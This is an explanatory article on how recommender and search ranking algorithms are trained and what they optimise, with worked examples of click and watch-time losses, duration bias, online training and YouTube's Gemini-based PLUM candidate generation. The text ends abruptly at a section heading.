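# How recommendation and search ranking algorithms are trained, and what they optimise

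## What does a ranking algorithm do, and where does its objective sit?

A ranking algorithm orders items, such as videos, web pages, posts or products, for a person who will look at only a few of them. Large video platforms, social networks, shops and search engines build these algorithms with machine learning. Engineers fit a model to records of what earlier users clicked, watched and rated, and the model's predictions largely determine what the next user sees.

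Video platforms need ranking because even a heavy user can watch very little of the catalogue. People upload more than 20 million videos a day to YouTube, according to its press figures. The research firm Omdia put the total at 29 billion in December 2025 and found that the least-watched 99% get 9% of the viewing time, as the trade outlet Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports. On the platform behind the field experiment *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the average user gets about 400 videos a day.

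When a viewer opens a video app and types nothing, the app has to choose perhaps ten videos to show. A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders items for someone who has not typed a query. Each showing of one item to one user is an *impression*, and the ordered list on the screen is a *slate*. The viewer's recorded actions, such as clicking, watching for eleven minutes, sharing or commenting, are *engagement*. A *satisfaction signal* is evidence of whether the viewer valued the video, such as a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Sources differ on where to draw the line between the two. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment on Netflix, counts a thumbs-up as engagement, while YouTube's explainer *On YouTube's recommendation system* treats a like as a sign that the viewer was satisfied.

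### From the catalogue to the screen

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system YouTube runs, divides a large video recommender into four stages.

*Candidate generation* comes first, and cuts the catalogue down to a size that a slower model can handle. On YouTube, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers. The short-video platform in *GoalRank* (2025) sends 120 candidates out of tens of millions to the next stage and shows six. Because candidate generation has to cover the whole catalogue, its comparisons are coarse. A common method gives every user and every video an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned so that related users and videos lie close together, and picks the videos nearest to the user. Several generators can run side by side. One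 might pick videos similar to those the user watched recently, while another picks videos that are popular in the user's country.

Next, a *ranking model* predicts how this viewer would respond to each candidate. Only a few hundred videos are left, so the model can use much more detail, such as the viewer's history, language and country, the time of day, and the video's title and tags. It usually makes several predictions per video, including the chance of a click and how long the viewer would watch after clicking.

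A list needs a single order, so the third stage combines each item's predictions into one number, the *ranking score*, and sorts the items by it. For example, the feed code that the social network X published in 2026 multiplies the probability of each predicted action by a weight and adds up the results, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

Sorting by score judges every video separately, so the ten best may all come from the same channel. *Re-ranking* addresses this by spreading out the topics. It also drops videos the viewer has already rejected and moves fresher ones up. Business rules can be applied at this stage too. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists monetisation among the purposes of re-ranking, along with diversity and fairness. In the online shop that *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes, the final list depends on the score, filters, the mix of suppliers' goods and rules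 about position.

YouTube provides an example of such a correction. Viewers tend to give higher ratings to what they already know, so a model that learns from ratings favours familiar channels and the feed becomes repetitive. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides each predicted rating by the average predicted rating for videos of equal familiarity. This compares a video from an unknown channel with other unfamiliar videos, whose ratings tend to be lower than those of old favourites. The paper reports that in live tests viewers spent a larger share of their time on novel videos while total watch time held steady. The confidence intervals in its comparison table do not contain the method's own estimates, so this report omits the effect sizes. The paper calls the method "post-ranking", yet the corrected ratings feed into the ranking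 score. The stages are conventions, and engineers count them differently. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) has two, and Google's course has three.

Search uses much the same machinery, but the person has typed a query, which states at least roughly what they want, and the engine can compare each page with it. A recommender has to use something else in place of the query. Google's *Scoring*, another unit of the same course, lists the viewer's watch history, language, country and time of day as "query features". YouTube's homepage relies mainly on watch history, whereas the "Up Next" panel relies mainly on the video now playing, according to a YouTube help page. The EU's Digital Services Act, whose text Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reprints, defines "recommender system" to include the ordering of search results. The narrower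 engineering sense, which excludes search, is more useful here because a query gives engineers something to judge results against that a recommender lacks.

### How a model learns from the log

Each impression leaves a line in a log: which viewer, which video, which position on the screen, and what happened next. Such a line is a training example, and the recorded outcome is its *label*. For a model that predicts clicks, the label *y* is 1 if the viewer clicked and 0 otherwise. The model reads the description of viewer and video and returns a probability *p*. A formula, the *training loss*, then measures how wrong the prediction was. For clicks the usual formula is cross-entropy:

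loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

When a model gives a cooking video a 10% chance of a click, the loss is 2.30 if the viewer clicks and 0.11 if they scroll past. A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 either way.

Training consists of changing the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside it that turn a description into a prediction, so that the loss comes down. In the simplest model each feature *x* of the example has one weight *w*, and the model converts the weighted sum of the features into a probability. After each example, the training program moves every weight a little:

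new *w* = *w* − η(*p* − *y*)*x*

Here η is the step size. Let *x* be 1 when the viewer has watched this channel before, and let *p* and η both be 0.1. A click raises the weight by 0.09, and a scroll past lowers it by 0.01. If one viewer in ten clicks, the nine decreases cancel the one increase and the weight settles. A neural network has far more parameters, and the program needs calculus to work out how much each one contributed to the error, but it still predicts, compares the prediction with the result, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

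Engineers then test the model on examples they kept out of training. YouTube, for example, asks viewers in surveys to rate a video from one to five stars. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube withholds some of the real ratings from training to check how accurate the predictions are.

The training loss falls when predictions become more accurate, whether the model is predicting a click or no click. If nobody clicked on anything in a feed, a model that predicted exactly that would have a loss near zero. The pressure towards more clicks comes from sorting items by these predictions, not from the training itself.

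### Four places to look for the objective

There are at least four answers to what a ranking algorithm optimises, depending on whether one looks at the training loss, the ranking score, the test that a change must pass, or the company's purpose. YouTube has published enough to give all four answers for one system, the Learned Ranking Function of Wu and colleagues.

Part of that system is a small network that predicts *lift*, the expected gain in a viewer's satisfaction over the period ahead if they click on a given video rather than leave the list. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted satisfaction and the satisfaction YouTube later measured, so the objective at this level is accurate prediction.

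The version that YouTube first launched ranked videos by predicted click rate multiplied by the lift, with fixed weights to include secondary objectives. Sorting by this score favours an outcome, because it puts the videos with the largest expected gain at the top. The choice of score can matter more than the quality of the predictions. For example, a tutorial might have a 10% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a like, while a gossip clip has 20% and 0.5%. If a like counts twice as much as a click, the clip ranks higher, by 0.21 to 0.16. If a like counts ten times as much, the tutorial ranks higher, by 0.40 to 0.25. The model and its loss are the same in both cases. Google's course advises developers to choose the scoring function carefully, because a bad choice can fill the screen with click-bait or overly long videos.

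Companies decide whether to launch a changed system by running an *A/B test*, not by looking at either of these numbers. Randomly chosen users get the changed system, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups on a *launch metric*. YouTube's metric in this case was long-term cumulative user satisfaction. The new function beat the old by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%), and YouTube launched it. Gains of this size are normal. *NEXT* (2026) reports a 0.53% rise in watch time from a test of several weeks on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, along with "guardrail" measures (negative feedback, safety, speed) that must not get significantly worse. The paper also explains why accuracy on old logs was not enough to decide the launch. A system scores well on such measures by repeating what people watched before, and scores worse for a good suggestion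 that nobody had yet had the chance to click.

The launch metric has a large cumulative influence, even though each gain is small, because it is used to filter every change the engineers try. Google says that it ran more than 700,000 experiments on its search engine in 2023 and made 4,781 launches. Engineers, search analysts, and legal and privacy experts review the data from those experiments and approve or reject each change. After years of this process, a system will reflect whatever the reviewers measured, even if the measure appears in no loss function.

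The metric is meant to serve a broader company aim. YouTube tells video makers that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Netflix's recommender optimises for plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for keeping members over the long term. These are public statements by companies that have other interests, chiefly revenue. *Recommendation Power* (2026), by the law scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz, gives a fuller list of objectives. It starts from a benchmark of independent advice and adds fifteen others that could lead a platform to depart from it.

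| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

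Public debate about these systems focuses mostly on engagement, which is only half of one entry out of fifteen. Several entries can also apply at once. Each extra hour of viewing gives an ad-funded app more room for advertisements and more information about the viewer's tastes. This overlap makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a system is optimising. Franck and Peitz point out that users often cannot tell whether an item is at the top because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform favours its own products.

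### When the levels disagree

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how a ranking score can differ from a launch metric. A viewer who ignores the suggestions beside a video may return later through the homepage and find something good there, so their score subtracts the satisfaction the viewer would have had anyway. When they removed the subtraction, satisfaction from the watch page's suggestions rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across all of YouTube fell by 0.46%. Both changes were well outside the margin of error. A team judged on the watch page's numbers would have counted the worse system as an improvement.

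A launch metric can diverge from the company's aim in the same way. In the best-known case, described by Kohavi and colleagues (2012), a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably because people who had not found their answer searched again and clicked on more advertisements. These were two of Bing's key measures of progress, so the bug looked like a large improvement on both. Adding a second condition to the test helps to expose such cases but does not eliminate them. For a later trial of extra links in advertisements, Bing (2013) required higher revenue per user without harm to the main engagement measures. Revenue rose, but the user measures got worse.

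YouTube's early recommendations relied on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it considered time spent watching closer to what viewers valued, but watch time had its own faults, so the company later added surveys. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, from the design of the recommender to staff pay.

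## How does a model learn to predict what someone will click or watch?

Suppose a video app shows a viewer a cooking video at eight in the evening, and the viewer taps it and watches for 300 seconds. Before a model can learn from this, software must join two records that arrive separately. One describes the viewer and the video at the moment of ranking, and the other contains the viewer's response.

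### From a logged impression to a training example

The description consists of *features*, the inputs the model uses to make its prediction. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) lists typical ones from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. Viewer features include location, device, time of day and past behaviour. Video features include topic, creator, length and how earlier viewers responded.

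*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, joins features to responses. One queue carries features and another carries user actions. A program matches them by a key unique to each request and writes out a training example. Some actions come late, since a person may buy a product days after first seeing it. The unmatched features would not fit in memory, so the program keeps them on disk.

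When a viewer ignores a video, there is no action to record, so the software needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, waits at least 15 minutes overall and until the listener has been inactive for a few minutes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). A label of 0 therefore means nothing happened before the wait ended.

The features also have to date from the moment of the recommendation. By the time the cooking example is used for training, the viewer's history already contains the cooking video. A model trained on that history could find the answer in its input, and would then make poor predictions in live use, when the viewer hasn't chosen yet. Yandex stores a timestamp with every recommendation and rebuilds the history as it was then. It also throws out traffic from bots and experimental models.

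One impression usually yields several labels. The cooking video might get a 1 for the click, 300 for the seconds watched, and 0 each for liking and sharing. Some outcomes are rare. The ranking model in *Chain Dimension Scaling* (2026), which serves a short-video platform with billions of requests a day, learns to predict several that occur only once in 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

### Logistic regression and neural networks

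The simplest click model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, is *logistic regression*. In full, with a constant *b* added to the sum, it reads:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The *odds* of a click, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^*z*, so each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. With *b* = −4 and no other features, the chance of a click is 1.8%. Adding the feature "has watched this channel before" with a weight of 1.1 triples the odds and raises the chance to 5.2%.

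Odds also help save computation. Viewers ignore far more videos than they click on, so ByteDance trains on only a sample of the ignored ones and corrects the odds afterwards. Suppose 20 of 1,000 impressions lead to a click and engineers keep one in ten of the other 980. The model learns odds of 20/98, which correspond to a click rate of 17%. Multiplying the odds by 0.1 gives 20/980 and restores the true rate of 2%.

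In logistic regression, a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. A video in Portuguese should score higher for viewers who understand Portuguese than for everyone else, but separate weights for the video's language and the viewer's language cannot express that. Engineers can add a feature for "the languages match", but there are too many useful combinations to add them all by hand.

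A neural network learns such combinations from the data. It passes the features through several layers, each of which computes many weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Without the non-linear function, the stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The last layer can still be a logistic regression that takes the earlier layers' outputs as its inputs. The network that Zhan and colleagues tested turns its features into 576 numbers, reduces these in steps to 512, 256, 128 and 64, and computes its prediction from those 64.

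Most of a large recommender's parameters are in its embeddings. One of ByteDance's production models has about 1,000 embedding tables, and the company's models usually take up several terabytes. Liu and colleagues leave out user and video IDs that occur only a few times, because there is too little data to learn good embeddings for them.

Some newer systems drop hand-made features. Yandex replaced a set of models that used hundreds of features with a single network that works from the listener's history of tracks, likes and playing times. In a live test on smart speakers, total listening time rose by 6.30%.

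### From clicks to seconds watched

YouTube added watch time as a signal in 2012 because counting every click as a success rewarded misleading titles. The company gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one video after another and finds only people talking about the match.

The useful quantity for ranking is the expected watch time *per impression*, which is the chance of a click multiplied by the average time watched after a click. The system that Covington and Adams described in 2016 estimates it with a single ranking network, which learns to tell clicked impressions from unclicked ones through *weighted logistic regression*. In the cross-entropy loss, each clicked impression is weighted by the number of seconds watched, and each unclicked impression has a weight of one.

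To see why it works, take *N* impressions that have identical features, so that the model must give them all the same *p*. Viewers click on *k* of them and watch for *S* seconds in total. The weighted loss is

loss = −[*S* log *p* + (*N* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives *S*/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). Rearranging this gives the odds:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *S*/(*N* − *k*)

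The true average watch time per impression is *S*/*N*. The odds differ only in the denominator, which leaves out clicked impressions, so the two are almost the same when clicks are rare. With 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks and 6,000 seconds watched, the odds are 6,000/980 = 6.12, and the true average is 6.0 seconds per impression. The model's *p* is now 86%, which can no longer be read as a click probability. YouTube ranks videos using the odds, e^*z*, without converting them to a probability.

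The approximation fails when clicks are common. If the same 6,000 seconds come from 500 clicks, the odds are 6,000/500 = 12, double the true average. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, confirms this with simulated data. The estimate was almost exact at a click rate of 0.1%, but at 50% it was 12.6 when the true value was 6.3. The post also warns that discarding most of the unclicked impressions makes clicks common in the training data even if they are rare in reality, so the weights need a correction for the sampling.

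The error can change the ranking because it multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 − click rate), which differs between videos, rather than by the same amount for all of them. Suppose one video has a click rate of 2% and viewers who click watch for 400 seconds, while another has a click rate of 30% and a watch time of 25 seconds. The first is worth 8.0 seconds per impression and the second 7.5. But the odds are 8.2 for the first and 10.7 for the second, so the model wrongly ranks the video with the higher click rate first.

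The method suited YouTube's pages of thumbnails because click rates there were around 1%, according to Zhan and colleagues. It does not suit a full-screen feed that plays videos automatically, because nobody has to click. If engineers counted every play as a click, there would be no unclicked impressions, so *N* − *k* would be zero and training would push the odds up without limit.

Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to Kuaishou's feed by counting a view as positive if it was longer than 60% of all views. This makes 40% of the examples positive, which would inflate the estimates by about two thirds, so they multiply the odds by one minus the predicted chance of a positive. The calculation still ignores the seconds watched in all the shorter views. In their tests, the adapted method was off by 66 seconds on average, compared with 28 for a model that predicted seconds directly. But ranking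 depends on the order of the estimates, and the adapted method put 69.4% of pairs of views in the right order, against 68.4% for the direct model. In a live test, it also raised watch time by 0.18%.

### Duration bias

Seconds watched also depend on how long a video is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Scalar* that a viewer who watches for ten seconds has nearly finished a 12-second clip but has given up early on a 60-second one. A system that ranks by expected seconds will tend to rank the longer clip higher even if the viewer is less interested in it, which is called *duration bias*. Zhan and colleagues found that impressions on Kuaishou shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months. The shift can reinforce itself, because longer videos then supply more of the training data.

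Raw watch time favours long videos, but dividing it by the video's length favours short ones, because a viewer can finish a five-second clip before deciding whether to skip it.

Zhan and colleagues instead group views of videos of similar length and replace each view's watch time with its rank within the group. For example, ten seconds of a 12-second clip might be longer than 70% of views in its group, which gives a label of 0.7, while ten seconds of a one-minute video might get 0.3. A single model learns to predict these ranks. To rank videos for a viewer, the system converts each predicted rank back into seconds using the watch times recorded for the video's group.

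Long videos keep an advantage after the conversion. If the model predicts 0.7 for both a short clip and a long video, the long video's prediction converts to more seconds, so it ranks higher. Zhan and colleagues intend this because they regard the extra seconds as a real property of long videos and want to remove only the distortion that comes from showing them too often.

In a one-day test with more than 15 million users in each group, the method raised watch time by 0.75% compared with predicting seconds directly. A typical improvement on Kuaishou is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test supports the claim that the method predicts watch time better but gives little reason to think that viewers liked the videos more. The offline results suggest that most of the gain in ordering came from replacing seconds with ranks, which stops a few very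 long views from dominating the loss. Direct prediction put 68.4% of pairs in the right order. Using ranks without grouping by duration raised this to 70.8%, and using 30 duration groups raised it to 71.5%.

Another correction accounts for a video's length, which limits how long anyone can watch it. A viewer who finishes a 12-second clip might have watched for a minute if the clip had been longer. *Hierarchical Exponential–Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov et al., 2026) describes a method that treats the recorded time as a cut-off version of this unobserved "counterfactual" watch time and tries to estimate the full amount.

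### Predicting the whole distribution

Viewers in a short-video feed often either skip a video at once or watch it to the end. Suppose half of them leave a one-minute video after two seconds and half finish it. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 31 seconds, although nobody watches for 31 seconds. *FlowTime* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this "mean collapse" and treats it as a basic flaw of ordinary regression.

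Whether this is a flaw depends on what the prediction is for. If a platform wants to maximise total seconds watched, 31 is the right number because it is the video's average watch time per impression. But if the platform also wants to avoid skips, the average isn't enough, because another one-minute video that everyone watches for about 31 seconds would get the same prediction despite having no skips.

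Several models published in 2026 therefore predict how likely each possible watch time is. Gulevskaia and colleagues, who work at the Russian company VK, use one curve for skips and several for real viewing:

*f*(*y*) = *s* · λe^(−λ*y*) + (1 − *s*) · [*w*₁*g*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*g*₂(*y*) + …]

Here *f*(*y*) is the predicted density at watch time *y*, and *s* is the chance of a skip. The skip curve starts high at zero and falls quickly, with an average of 1/λ seconds. Each *g* is a bell curve, centred for instance on the watch time of a partial or complete view, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A neural network computes these numbers from the features. The main part of the loss is −log *f*(*y*) for the observed watch time, so training raises the curve at observed watch times. In the example above, *s* would be 0.5, the skip curve would average two seconds and one bell curve would be centred on 60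 seconds. The overall average is still 31 seconds, but the platform can now also calculate the chance of a skip or a completed view.

This kind of model is fragile because a bell curve can shrink to a narrow spike on a single training example, which improves the loss but doesn't help the model predict new examples. An earlier version with this problem ordered only 65.9% of pairs correctly on VK's data, compared with 70.7% for ordinary regression. The new version reached 71.9%, partly because its bell curves start out evenly spaced. That is still far from reliable, since guessing would get 50%.

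VK then ran a live test for six weeks, swapping the two groups of users after the first month. In the first month, videos per session rose by 9.3%, from 28.5 to 31.2, and skips within three seconds fell by 6.2%. Dislikes fell by 8.3% and shares rose by 14.6%. Despite the better predictions of watch time, total viewing time did not change (−0.03%), and there was no meaningful change in likes.

Ma and colleagues' network predicts how long someone will watch a video by generating possible watch times from random numbers, guided by the distributions of past watch times for that viewer and that video. This lets it distinguish viewers who either skip or finish videos from those who tend to linger, even when their interest is the same. Leaving out the viewer's history increased the prediction error by 3.9%, compared with 2.4% for the video's history. In a six-day test on 10% of the traffic of a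 platform with more than 400 million daily users, viewing time rose by 1.04% (95% confidence interval 0.91% to 1.18%).

The *Beyond a Scalar* model sorts views into four types: early exit, partial view, completion and "overplay", which means watching for more than 110% of the video's length. It predicts the probability of each type along with the watch time. On three public datasets, its average error was 1.9% to 8.5% lower than that of the best of nine other methods. It had a much larger lead in finding videos that people would finish or overplay, mostly because its final ranking step was trained for that purpose. When Liu and colleagues gave three of the other models the same final step, most of the lead disappeared. Overplay is also an ambiguous label, because the viewer may have chosen to watch again or the app may have looped the video with nobody watching.

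### Retraining on fresh data

Users' interests change quickly and new videos arrive constantly, so a model's predictions get worse unless engineers update it. The older practice was to retrain the model periodically on a large batch of logs. With Monolith, ByteDance moved to *online training*, in which the model keeps learning from new examples while it is in service.

The main obstacle was size, because copying several terabytes to the live servers every few minutes is impractical. But only a small fraction of users and videos produce new data in any one minute, so ByteDance copies only the embeddings that have changed, every minute or so, and updates the rest of the network once a day. It estimates that 100,000 changed embeddings take up about 400 megabytes.

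The Monolith team used a public set of advertising data to test how much frequent updates improve a model. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without online training, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. Most of the gain came with the five-hour updates, and updating more than once an hour added little. The gain was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where AUC improved by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, so the value of fresh data evidently varies a lot between services.

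Similar systems are now common. The advertising model in *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) learns continuously from Kuaishou's stream of impressions, clicks and watch times. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, refreshes its index of advertisements every few minutes or faster, according to *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026). Yandex Music deploys new weights every ten minutes. The median delay between a listener's action and the deployment of a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes, including the 15-minute wait for responses. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports the same ten-minute cycle and a delay that is typically less than an hour.

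A feed can respond to a viewer well before the model is retrained, because the viewer's history is an input to the model. Yandex immediately adds each new event to a record of the listener's last 72 hours. The model can use that record on the next request without any change to its weights, so a listener who skips three jazz tracks may get less jazz straight away. Retraining instead changes how the model responds to everyone with a similar history.

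Some services can update their models less often. Tubi, a video-streaming service, retrains its ranking model daily, according to *TubiFM* (2026). *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes combining three kinds of update: small adjustments on the live servers within the hour, a full copy of the latest parameters every hour, and complete retraining after days or weeks, when engineers change the model's design.

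## How are a few hundred candidates found among billions of videos?

Candidate generation first finds a few hundred videos worth comparing, and a ranking model then compares them. In YouTube's 2016 system, Covington and Adams treated candidate generation as a classification problem with millions of classes, where the model predicts which video a given viewer will watch next at a given time.

### Predicting the next watch

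The 2016 network turns the viewer's history and current situation into an embedding *u*. Every video *i* has an embedding *v*ᵢ of the same length. To score a video, the system takes the *dot product* of the two embeddings, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(next watch is *i*) = e^(*v*ᵢ·*u*) / Σⱼ e^(*v*ⱼ·*u*)

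The sum in the denominator runs over every video *j* in the catalogue. Suppose there are only three videos and the viewer's embedding is (1, 2). A cooking video at (1, 1) scores 3, a football match at (1, 0) scores 1 and a gossip clip at (2, −1) scores 0. Their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The training loss is −log P for the video the viewer actually watched. Here it is 0.17 if they watched the cooking video and 3.17 if they watched the gossip clip. Calculus gives the change in *u* that reduces the loss fastest:

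change in *u* = η(*v*ᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼ*v*ⱼ)

The training program adjusts the network's parameters to move the viewer's embedding towards that of the watched video and away from the average of the model's predictions. It also adjusts the video embeddings. After many examples, videos with similar audiences have embeddings that are close together.

With millions of videos, computing the full denominator for every example would take far too long. Covington and Adams instead estimated it from a sample of several thousand videos that the viewer did not watch, known as *negatives*. If the program makes *n* draws and picks video *j* with probability *q*ⱼ each time, the estimate of the sum is

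(1/*n*) Σ e^(*v*ⱼ·*u*) / *q*ⱼ

where the sum now covers only the sampled videos. Dividing by *q*ⱼ means that a video the program draws 100 times as often counts for a hundredth as much each time, so the estimate is right on average. Without this correction, training would push down the most frequently drawn videos too hard.

In live use, the system can skip the denominator because it is the same for every video. The most probable videos are those with the largest dot products, and finding them is called a *nearest-neighbour search*. Checking every video would still be slow, so the system sorts the embeddings into groups in advance and searches only the promising groups. This misses a few good matches but is much faster.

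The loss is the same whether the viewer enjoyed a video or regretted watching it. Engineers can account for the difference only by choosing which watches to train on or how heavily to weight them.

By 2025, YouTube's best model for this stage was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but it still kept a separate embedding for each of roughly ten million videos. The embedding tables were so large that the Transformer itself held only 0.4% of the model's parameters. Such embeddings work well for popular videos but badly for new or obscure ones.

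### Spelling a video as a few tokens

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube and Google DeepMind adapted Gemini, Google's language model, to find candidates. A language model generates text one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Giving each of several billion videos its own token is impractical, so PLUM represents each video by a *Semantic ID*, a short sequence of tokens from a much smaller set.

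To make the IDs, a network first compresses what it can extract from a video's text, images and sound into one embedding. The system then approximates the embedding in steps, using a list of numbered reference points, or *codebook*, at each step. Take a two-number embedding of (5.3, 2.1):

1. The nearest point in the first codebook is number 12, at (5, 3). The first token is 12, and subtracting the point leaves a remainder of (0.3, −0.9).
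2. The point nearest to that remainder in the second codebook is number 7, at (0, −1). The second token is 7, and the remainder is now (0.3, 0.1).
3. The nearest point in the third codebook is number 3, at (0.25, 0), which gives the third token.

The video's ID is 12-7-3. Adding the three points gives (5.25, 2), close to the original. Early tokens capture broad differences and later ones add detail, so two jazz videos will probably share their first tokens. A model that has learned something about one jazz video can then apply it to another that few people have watched.

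PLUM extends TIGER, an earlier method of this kind, in several ways. One change incorporates viewers' behaviour into the IDs through an extra term in the training loss, which gives similar embeddings to videos that people often watch together. PLUM measures the effect of this term with *recall@10*, the share of cases in which the video someone actually watched was among the model's first ten suggestions. In a simplified version of the model, recall was 14.4% with all the changes and 12.6% without this term, barely above the 12.3% for the old IDs. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the behavioural information, although removing some of the other changes also lowered recall by more than a percentage point.

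### Teaching Gemini to recommend

Gemini's original training did not include these tokens, so YouTube adds them to the model's vocabulary and continues training it on about 260 billion tokens of new data. Half the examples are watch histories, which list each video's ID with details such as its channel and how much of it the viewer watched. The other half link IDs to text, including titles, descriptions and transcripts of speech. On both kinds of example, the model is trained to predict the next token.

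This step matters more than starting from a language model. He and colleagues compared four versions after they had fine-tuned each one to find candidates:

| Starting point | Recall@10 without the extra training | Recall@10 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Once the model has trained on histories and video text, starting from Gemini adds only 0.01. The model apparently learns most of what this task requires from YouTube's own data.

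Fine-tuning then teaches the model to generate the ID of the video a viewer clicked on next, given their history and current context. For an ID with *L* tokens, the loss for one click is

loss = −Σₜ *r* · log P(tokenₜ | context, history, earlier tokens)

where *t* runs from 1 to *L*, and *r* is a "handcrafted reward signal" for that viewer's click on that video. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole ID, so the loss is just −*r* log P(video). A click with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a reward of 0.1.

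The effect is easiest to see for many clicks by viewers whose histories and contexts are identical. If video *i* gets *n*ᵢ clicks with an average reward of *r*ᵢ, the loss is lowest when

P(*i*) = *n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

Suppose a gossip clip gets 80 clicks with an average reward of 0.1, while a tutorial gets 20 clicks with an average reward of 0.9. A model trained on clicks alone would learn probabilities of 80% for the clip and 20% for the tutorial. Weighting each click by its reward gives totals of 8 and 18, so the model learns 31% for the clip and 69% for the tutorial. The weighted probabilities reflect both what people click on and which clicks the engineers consider worth having. In an ordinary click model, the engineers' judgement enters only with the ranking score, but here it is part of the training loss.

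To save computation, YouTube samples clicks according to their reward *r* and gives each sampled click equal weight, instead of computing the loss for every click and multiplying it by *r*. If the chance of choosing a click is proportional to *r*, the average effect on the model is the same, but less computation goes to clicks that would hardly count. The reward still applies only to clicks that happened. For one group of experiments, the paper describes the selection as based on "user engagement and satisfaction signals".

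To recommend videos, the model generates several IDs by *beam search*. It keeps the most probable first tokens, extends each with possible second tokens, keeps the best combinations, and continues until the IDs are complete. The model needs no nearest-neighbour search. More than 95% of the IDs it generates belong to real videos. Beam search gave better but somewhat less varied recommendations than drawing tokens at random.

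### Better by which measure?

He and colleagues compared the recommendations from a PLUM model with those from the older embedding model. In this table, 1.00 would mean no difference:

| Measure, PLUM divided by older model | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Watch time per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Fraction of the video watched per view | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| Number of videos needed to cover 95% of impressions | 2.60 | 13.24 |

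PLUM did better on every measure for Shorts, YouTube's short videos. For long videos, it improved click-through by 42% but reduced watch time per view by 28%, so a team that judged models by watch time per view might reject it.

If each click counts as one view, watch time per impression was roughly unchanged (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02), because people clicked more often but watched for less time after each click. They also watched a larger fraction of each video, so PLUM's choices must have been shorter, perhaps a little over half as long (0.72/1.32 = 0.55). Because the fraction watched favours short videos, its rise is weak evidence that the recommendations were better. The drop in watch time per view is equally weak evidence that they were worse. A viewer who wants a recipe may be happier with a six-minute video than a twelve-minute one, and none of these measures shows whether viewers were happier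 with the shorter videos.

In live tests, YouTube also added PLUM's suggestions to the existing pool of candidates, while the control group got the same number of extra candidates from the older model. Click-through on the panel of recommendations rose by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts. These gains are far smaller than 42% and 33% because PLUM supplied only some of the candidates and the ranking model still chose among them. Views rose by 0.80% and 0.39%, and satisfaction by 0.06% and 0.39%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the 0.06% may be noise, and total watch time is not among its four measures. YouTube nevertheless adopted PLUM for both kinds of video. Training PLUM takes less than 0.55 times the total computation of training the older model, because it needs about 250 million examples a day instead of several billion.

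### Controlling what the model generates

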